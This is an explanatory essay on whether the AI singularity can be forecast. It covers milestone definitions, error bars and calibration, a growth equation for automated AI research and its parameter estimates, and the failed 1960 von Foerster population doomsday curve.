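# Can the AI singularity be forecast? Arguments, methods and error bars

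## What is being predicted, and what an error bar says

The AI singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress take months. Forecasters have tried to date it for decades. Their current dates for it, or for milestones on the way to it, range from 2027 into the twenty-second century. To judge a forecast, a reader has to know which event it predicts and what the forecaster means by the range of years around the date.

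The core argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. His conclusion also overlooks that each improvement might be harder to make than the last, and the growth equation that forecasters now use depends on whether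 it is.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" to a wide audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intellect, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that John von Neumann had earlier spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge saw several routes to greater-than-human intellect, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain, so a forecast about AI alone covers only part of what he had in mind.

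### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a finite time at which a growing quantity becomes infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the term in this strict sense and illustrates it with an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research at human speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will likely rule this out, and that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before physics does. The time at which the equation gives an infinite value is best read as a date by which it must have stopped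 describing the world.

Very fast AI progress is a looser idea, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Hutter reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for it, meaning a rapid rise of intelligence far beyond the human level. In November 2026 METR, an independent research organisation, published an eleven-week investigation of AI development inside the company Anthropic. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that in one year Anthropic had made progress that would have taken roughly two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed most of this large acceleration to AI. Making three years of progress in six months would require six times the earlier pace, and there is no agreed threshold at which acceleration becomes an explosion.

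Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which people can no longer predict what will happen. Good had hinted at this limit when he declined to guess what design principles ultraintelligent machines would devise. Such a limit could exist without any quantity becoming infinite. It applies to the world after the singularity and does not by itself stop anyone from estimating when the singularity will come. Vinge made such an estimate himself.

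### The milestones that forecasters date

Nobody could say on which day progress became "very fast", so forecasters mostly predict when machines will have particular abilities. Several of the definitions now in use come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point when the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human programmers rather than AI help with coding. People might still decide which experiments were worth running. They would no longer need to with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly at the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is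 the closest to Good's argument, because machines take over the design of machines.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a more advanced milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

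High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in large surveys of AI researchers, does not fit neatly into this order. It means machines that, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes manual work, so HLMI could arrive after a superintelligence that does only intellectual work. An older survey used the same term for a much lower standard. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, that survey required only that machines "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

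| Milestone | Date given | Forecaster, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | AI Futures Project, April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| HLMI | Median of 2047 | AI researchers surveyed in 2023, in Sarma and colleagues |
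| Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 | The same survey |

Without the last column, the Superhuman AI Researcher would seem to arrive before the Automated Coder, which makes little sense because research includes coding. The two appear out of order because the forecasters changed their minds between April and November, mainly in response to METR's findings at Anthropic.

The two survey rows are harder to reconcile, since the same survey produced medians 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in two ways. In their summary, they treat full automation of labour as a more demanding event, because someone must build the machines and businesses must also deploy them. Elsewhere, they list the gap among framing effects, in which answers shift with the wording of a question. The surveyed researchers could be right about both dates if they were dating separate events, but at least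 one date is badly off if they were dating nearly the same event and the wording changed their answers.

Some disagreements disappear once it is clear that the forecasts are about different events. In an example from the same review, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is dating an ability and the other its spread through the economy. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so that lag may be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

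Small differences in wording also matter. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a prediction Redwood Research examines in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The company meant abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across *most* disciplines, which is a narrower range than TED-AI's "virtually all" cognitive tasks. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

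### Medians, ranges and calibration

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can spread probability over the years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is the year by which the chance reaches 10%. The mode is the most likely year. It can come well before the median when much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years.

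The scenario *AI 2027* shows how easily readers can confuse a forecast's modal year with its median. *Introducing AI 2027*, an accompanying essay, explains that the team kept the intelligence explosion in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year, although his median had moved to 2028. Other team members had later medians, some in the early 2030s. The essay suggests reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a four-in-five chance that events go more slowly.

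An error bar is a range with a stated probability that the quantity falls inside it. "Between 2030 and 2040" lacks that probability, so the speaker might mean even odds or near certainty. A 90% prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with 90% probability, and forecasters usually leave 5% on either side. A credible interval is a range to which someone assigns a stated probability of containing an unknown quantity, which may lie in the future or already be fixed. For the date of a future event, the two intervals can be the same.

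Measurements often come with a confidence interval. If its assumptions hold, a method for computing 95% intervals produces ones that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's researchers would not be surprised if AI progress had really sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The wider range presumably reflects doubts that more scores would not remove, such as whether the benchmarks track progress at all.

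Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur, and about nine in ten of the forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome. One forecast cannot show whether someone is calibrated, because even a perfect 90% interval misses one time in ten. Hardly any forecasts of human-level AI have been resolved, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses. Good calibration on short-term questions is some evidence of skill, but it does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

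A range of dates may also leave out the probability that the event never happens. Vinge gave a range of dates and later in the same essay wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all", but he gave no probability for that outcome. He wrote that one sign of it would be hardware performance leveling off because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of hardware design.

The omission can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose someone gives the event a 60% chance of ever happening and a median date of 2035 *if* it does. The chance that it happens by 2035 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance conditional on the event ever happening reaches five sixths (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5), which could be decades later. If the event had only a 40% chance of ever happening, the overall chance would never reach 50%, so there would be no overall median. The 2027 forecast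 for the Superhuman AI Researcher is also conditional. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a reader who thinks a slowdown is likely should lower the probability it gives.

### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose that Anna and Ben both give 2035 as their median for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Anna's 90% range is 2032 to 2040, and Ben's is 2027 to "never". Each year stands for its last day, and both forecasters give a 5% probability that it arrives before their range begins.

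Anna gives the event a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2032 and a 95% chance by the end of 2040, which leaves 5% for all later dates and "never" combined. Ben gives it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Since the upper end of his range is not a date, he must also give more than a 5% chance to the event never happening. His range doesn't determine his other probabilities, so the table uses one set of figures that fits it. The last column compares the probability each forecaster gave to what happened.

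| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2032 | 5% | 35% | Ben, 7 to 1 |
| From 2033 to 2040 | 90% | 30% | Anna, 3 to 1 |
| After 2040, or never | 5% | 35% | Ben, 7 to 1 |

An arrival in 2029 would count heavily against Anna's forecast, and so would 2040 passing without the event. Ben's range is hard to contradict, because only an arrival by the end of 2027 falls outside it and no one can ever observe "never". His forecast can still be compared with Anna's. If the event comes in 2036, she deserves the credit, because she gave that period three times as much probability as he did. Regularly giving such ranges would also count against Ben, because 90% intervals that contain the outcome every time are too wide.

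Waiting affects Ben's and Anna's forecasts differently. If the event has not happened by the end of 2032, Ben rules out the 35 points of probability he had placed on the years up to then. Of the remaining 65 points, 30 fall before the end of 2040. That is 46%, so his median moves beyond 2040, even though he has learned nothing else. Anna's median moves into 2036. Someone as unsure as Ben has to keep moving the date later as time passes without the event, even though this may look like evasion.

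The shared median would also mislead anyone who has to prepare. If a company planned to have its safeguards ready by the end of 2032, its risk of being late would be one in twenty according to Anna's figures and more than one in three according to Ben's.

Ben may be the more honest of the two or may just have avoided saying anything that could embarrass him, while Anna may know something or be overconfident. To judge between these possibilities, we have to ask whether anyone can forecast an event of this kind, and whether forecasters' ranges accurately reflect their uncertainty.

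## The feedback equation: why it allows an explosion soon or never

A forecast of an intelligence explosion has to account for how much AI progress speeds up AI research and what slows that research down. Economists who study innovation already had an equation relating research effort to progress, and forecasters have adapted it to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think an explosion is possible but call the evidence preliminary. In their equation, a modest change in one number determines whether an explosion happens within two years of full automation or not at all.

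### The growth law

Chan and colleagues consider improvements in software alone, with the stock of computer chips roughly constant. They write A for the quality of AI software, E for the amount of research effort, and dA/dt for the speed at which the software improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower and doubling the effort less than doubles the speed. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it would add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement would shrink.

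As long as people do the research and β is above zero, steady percentage growth requires more and more researchers. Full automation changes this because the software itself then supplies the research effort. If a new version of an AI needs half as much computing to do the same work, a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. Effort is then proportional to software quality, E = kA, and substituting this into the equation gives:

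dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^ε. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if ε is negative, growth slows down. Forecasters usually state the same condition using the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is positive.

Suppose software quality doubles, and the automated workforce doubles with it. Maintaining the same growth rate now takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. When r is below 1, this is more than double, so the larger workforce falls short and growth slows. When r equals 1, the workforce is exactly large enough, and growth continues at a constant rate. When r is above 1, the workforce is more than large enough, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

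Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone have taken to double the efficiency of AI training. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Together, the nine doublings take about seventeen months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the initial pace takes about five weeks.

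The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, with β still at 1.01 and the first doubling still at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 1.21 times as long | 8 years 2 months | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4½ months | Growth stays constant |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times as long | 17 months | A becomes infinite at 19 months |
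| 2.094 | 0.46 times as long | 8.4 months | A becomes infinite within a day |

This equation produces a slow explosion only if r is barely above 1. For the tenfold speed-up to arrive more than ten years after full automation, r must be between 1 and about 1.05. At higher values it arrives sooner, and at 1 or below it never arrives. These times are measured from the point when AI has taken over all of the research, and the equation doesn't predict when that will happen. So someone who accepts the equation and expects an explosion in 2080 must think either that full automation is decades away or that r is very close to 1.

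Chan and colleagues treat the infinite value as a point where the model breaks down. They note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population over one to two thousand years, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The paper also shows that the date in Chan's example depends on how one reads "4.5 months". If this is the length of the first doubling, A becomes infinite after 19 months. If it is only the initial pace, acceleration shortens the first doubling to 3.9 months and A becomes infinite after 16.65 months.

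### Estimating r from past research

Since nobody has observed fully automated AI research, estimates of r come from research done by people. When software quality grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubled once a year while software quality doubled 1.4 times a year, r would be 1.4.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. But the 90% credible intervals that Chan and colleagues report are wide, running from 0.727 to 2.094 for one subfield, about 0.4 to 2.7 for another, and roughly 1.1 to 3.2 for the third. Only the last excludes values below 1. The top and bottom rows of the table above use the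 two ends of the first interval. At r = 0.727, nine doublings take more than eight years and growth keeps slowing, while at r = 2.094 they take less than nine months. A central estimate above 1 is therefore weak grounds for saying that an explosion *will* follow automation.

These intervals express parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of the numbers in a model. They don't cover the possibility that the data measure the wrong thing or that the equation has the wrong form. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. The count misses outsiders who contributed to the field's progress if the field is defined narrowly, and includes people who didn't contribute if it is defined broadly.

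Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as software quality, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from larger computers. If so, r would be lower with a constant stock of chips than the historical figures suggest. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains otherwise. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

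The value λ = 1.40 is a reason for caution because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually assume that crowding and duplication keep λ at 1 or below. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. If λ and β were both too high by the same proportion, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

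A deeper problem is that A combines two kinds of improvement. AI can become cheaper to run, or it can become able to do new things. The equation assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher equal one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

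Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the research that AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Each has its own version of r, and in his model an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

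Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both estimates are above 1, but when he repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, an explosion occurred in only 49% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better data could change the 49% figure substantially. Tadepalli considers the figure less important than his finding about what to measure.

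### Ideas that get harder to find

The main economic argument against an explosion is that research yields less and less for the same effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research effort was rising substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. In its best-known example, maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

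Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a similar argument about AI in 2026. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the one before. They concluded from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that an explosion is therefore less likely.

The growth law already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which happens whenever β is above zero. An explosion only requires λ to be larger than β. In the chip example, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled about twenty times, which would put r at nearly 5. Some of that progress came from growing investment in equipment, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower. Even so, an industry can need ever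 more researchers and still have an r well above 1. Progress in chips did not become explosive, because a denser chip does not add a researcher to the next project, at least not in the way that a more efficient AI researcher would.

Garicano and Imas's finding on spending is harder to assess because the money pays for computing as well as researchers. A rising cost per unit of progress therefore does not measure how much extra *labour* the next improvement will need. The rising cost does suggest that progress could slow if automated researchers became plentiful but computing did not.

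The objection is stronger when applied to λ. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computing could support an automated workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers or more, whereas today's companies employ thousands. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but quickly stops helping with harder ones. If he is right, λ could be much lower for a workforce of millions than in the existing estimates, which are based on human researchers. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the current feedback loop falls short by a factor of five to ten.

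In *Value Explosions Are Rare*, the economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that processes in which one gain makes the next easier are uncommon and soon slow down. A company might hope that each new product feature will bring in the customers who pay for the next one, but this seldom goes on for long. Hanson makes an important exception for the world economy, where many small improvements have long made further improvements easier. Whether AI research is more like a single product or a whole economy is close to the point in dispute, so his general rule is a reason for doubt but doesn't settle the question.

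In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass people eventually but doubted, for several reasons, that runaway growth would follow. One was diminishing returns. Another was that speed is different from intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This second objection applies directly to the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and Tadepalli's separate condition for capability is one way to account for it.

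Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability at it. People have not made themselves much more intelligent by studying intelligence. This objection is weaker than it was in 2016, because AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish.

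He also argued from computational complexity. The work required to solve some problems grows so fast with their size that even exponentially better computers make little progress. Human researchers face the same problems but often get by with approximate solutions. Complexity could determine how good AI eventually becomes and still allow very rapid progress before then.

### Computing, data and experiments

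Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, but the growth law leaves them out. If AI companies had unlimited researchers but the same number of chips, most new ideas might have to wait to be tested.

The size of the effect depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose progress depends on computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). Doubling labour while computing stays constant then counts as only a third of a doubling of research effort. These weights come from an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to which they cut the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. The same cut would reduce the 1.39 in Chan's example to 0.46 and the top of the 0.727 to 2.094 interval to 0.70, so a single assumption about experiments can matter more than that whole error bar.

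*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online essay, describes a stricter formula in which labour and computing can only partly replace each other, so adding labour can speed up progress only so much. With a moderate limit on substitution, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, it takes a thousand times as much labour to make progress ten times as fast.

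A ceiling of 30 would rule out endless acceleration, but at 30 times the present speed, a year of progress would still take only about twelve days. An argument can therefore rule out a mathematical singularity without ruling out an intelligence explosion. The ceiling also depends on taking today's mix of researchers and chips as the starting point. If a company with the same chips had only one slow researcher, the formula would cap its progress at 30 times that researcher's pace, and today's large research teams are probably not held to so low a limit.

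*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, these limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers might avoid this by testing ideas on small models and estimating the results at full size. They already do so to some extent, but small experiments may reveal little about ever larger systems. Data from four companies cannot show whether small experiments would be enough for automated researchers who have every reason to economise on chips.

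Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. Much AI research also allows quick checks, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology relies more on slow physical experiments, so AI might quickly get better at improving AI while its knowledge of other fields grew more slowly.

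Tasks that resist automation need not prevent an explosion if their share of the work shrinks fast enough. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though people never hand over every task. But he leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so his 49% figure is based on the assumption that neither limits progress.

### The time around the loop

In the growth law, every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. Real AI companies have to design, train, test and deploy each system, and a training run alone can take three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it determines whether growth can become infinite in finite time.

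His proof treats progress as a series of rounds. Each round adds only a finite amount, so infinite growth by some date requires infinitely many rounds before that date. The time per round must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. It does in Yudkowsky's example, where each round takes half as long as the last. If the rounds took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the time per round would also approach zero, but the total would grow without limit. Only finitely many rounds would fit before any given date, so A would never become infinite, no matter how much each round achieved.

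Once the rounds shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding the same small amount every time is enough, and so are shrinking additions if their total has no upper limit. Li and colleagues reach a compatible result by putting a constant delay into Chan's growth law. When r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving a model's basic training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likewise suggests that basic training is relatively hard for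 AI agents to improve, because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and money.

If the generation time reaches a minimum, further growth depends on how much each round increases A. Growth becomes linear if every round adds the same amount, and exponential if every round multiplies A by the same factor. The exponential rate could be far above today's. If each round took one week and doubled A, the 52 doublings in a year would make A more than four million billion times as large. That would be an explosion by any reasonable definition, even though A would remain finite.

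Ord thinks it plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, then settle at a fast exponential rate once that time can't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches some ceiling. The ceiling might come from physics, silicon chips, the design of neural networks or missing training data. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 for such reasons. Nobody knows how far above present systems the ceiling lies, so an explosion could improve AI enormously before reaching it or stall early.

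This makes it harder to recognise an explosion from its beginning. Under the simple growth law, accelerating growth always leads to infinity at a definite date. But suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord points out that if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would accelerate forever, but the measure would still be finite at every date. Without the simple law, he argues, no finite stretch of data can show whether a process will reach infinity. Forecasters may find it more useful to know how long AI companies' development loops now take, and Ord suggests requiring the companies to report this.

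### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI can speed up research considerably without setting off an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, examines the threshold beyond which AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no human researchers or computing power for training. Chan and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached this threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

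The finding is compatible with METR's evidence that AI has accelerated progress at Anthropic. AI can make researchers more productive while a company is also adding chips and staff, yet still be too weak to drive the acceleration alone. To measure how far AI is from doing so, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this information, because much of it exists only inside the companies.

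## From a single date to a range of dates

If its parameters have specific values, the growth law gives a single date at which AI software would become infinitely good. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors at the University of Illinois used a law of the same form to forecast an infinite world population on 13 November 2026. They also gave a margin of error, and their forecast is old enough to check against events.

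### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying when they get crowded, but von Foerster's team argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming limits on its growth. The team therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. In terms of the AI growth law, their ε was about 1, compared with 0.39 in Chan and colleagues' example.

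When ε is 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and the population equals a constant divided by the time left until the singularity. The population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were about 67 years left, so the curve predicted doublings by about 1993, 2010 and 2018, with infinitely many more before the end of 2026.

The team fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7%. The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years, as IBTimes UK recounts in *End of the World Prediction*. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, so the exact day was probably a joke. The range ran from May 2021 to May 2032, but the team didn't say how likely the singularity was to fall within it.

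World population grew fastest in 1963, at about 2.3% a year. It still kept up with the curve until around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). This was possible because the curve required growth of only about 1.6% a year in 1963, so the real population was building up a lead. In 1987, Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The required rate rose to 2.9% in 1993 and 14% in 2020, while the real rate fell. By 2020 the curve implied more than 25 billion people, but the real population passed 8 billion only in 2022.

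The curve failed because the causes of population growth changed. The demographer Dean Spears explains in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the population had boomed because more children survived, not because people were having more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. The global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level.

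Von Foerster's team had tested their method by imagining earlier forecasters. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the equation and the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But both men lived in the period that the curve was fitted to. Nautilus reports in *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) that the economist Javier Birchenall chose an earlier observer. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000.

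Demographers objected to the equation from the start. One objection, repeated in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This rules out an infinite population, but the curve doesn't break the nine-month limit until the middle of 2025, so nobody could have used the objection to predict that growth would start to slow in the 1960s. In the 1960s and 1970s the curve was even more accurate than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low. Its accuracy over three decades was still no evidence that the singularity would come.

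The margin of 5.5 years measured how precisely the population estimates fixed the date, assuming the population kept following this kind of curve. It included parameter uncertainty (error in the fit) but not model uncertainty (the possibility that the curve would stop applying). Von Foerster's team did say that the population would approach infinity if it grew as it had for two thousand years, but a reader who saw only "2026, give or take five years" would have missed that condition.

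The date may also have been less certain than the margin suggested. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve and reports that a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fit reasonably well. Judging a fit by eye is a looser test than the team's calculation, but it shows that curves with very different end dates can look similar over the historical period.

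A half-joking essay from February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, repeats the exercise for AI. It fits hyperbolas to five measures, including benchmark scores and the price of running a model, and gets a date in 2034 with a 95% confidence interval. Only one of the five, the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour, curves towards a finite date, and it measures researchers' excitement rather than the machines' ability. Straight lines fit the other four better. Without the count of papers, the date jumps to the latest year the search allows. This kind of fit can produce a confidence interval for a singularity date even when there is little reason to expect a singularity.

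### Adding chance to the growth law

The growth law treats progress as smooth, so it leaves out chance. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. They say the resulting numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts.

In the model, the researchers, who are now AIs, repeatedly wait for the next software improvement. Each improvement multiplies the quality of the software by some factor, and the better software shortens the average wait for the next one. If each improvement doubles the quality and ε is 0.39, each average wait is 0.763 times as long as the one before.

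The actual waits vary a great deal around these averages. The model assumes that an improvement is as likely to arrive in the coming week if researchers have been waiting for a year as if they have just begun. When the average wait is 4.5 months, about one wait in twenty then lasts no more than a week, and one in twenty lasts over 13 months. The time until the explosion, in months, is

4.5 × (e₀ + 0.763 e₁ + 0.763² e₂ + …)

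where each e is a separate random number with an average of 1. The sum has infinitely many terms, but they shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. Its mean is 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or 19 months, which is also the date that the smooth law gives when the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Around this mean there is now a range. The explosion has a 5% chance of coming within 9.7 months and a 5% chance of taking more than 31.9 months.

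Most of the spread comes from the earliest waits, which are the longest, so one slow improvement at the start is enough to delay the whole process. The first wait accounts for 42% of the variance, the usual measure of spread, and the first three together account for 80%.

The width of the range also depends on how large the improvements are. In the table, every row starts at the same average pace.

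| Each improvement makes the software | Mean time to explosion | 5% and 95% points | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5 and 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4 and 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 and 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 and 57.0 months | 20% |

When progress consists of many small improvements, the short and long waits between them mostly cancel out. If it depends on a few large breakthroughs, chance matters much more, and both a very early and a very late explosion become more likely. Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free choice because no existing measurement corresponds to it directly.

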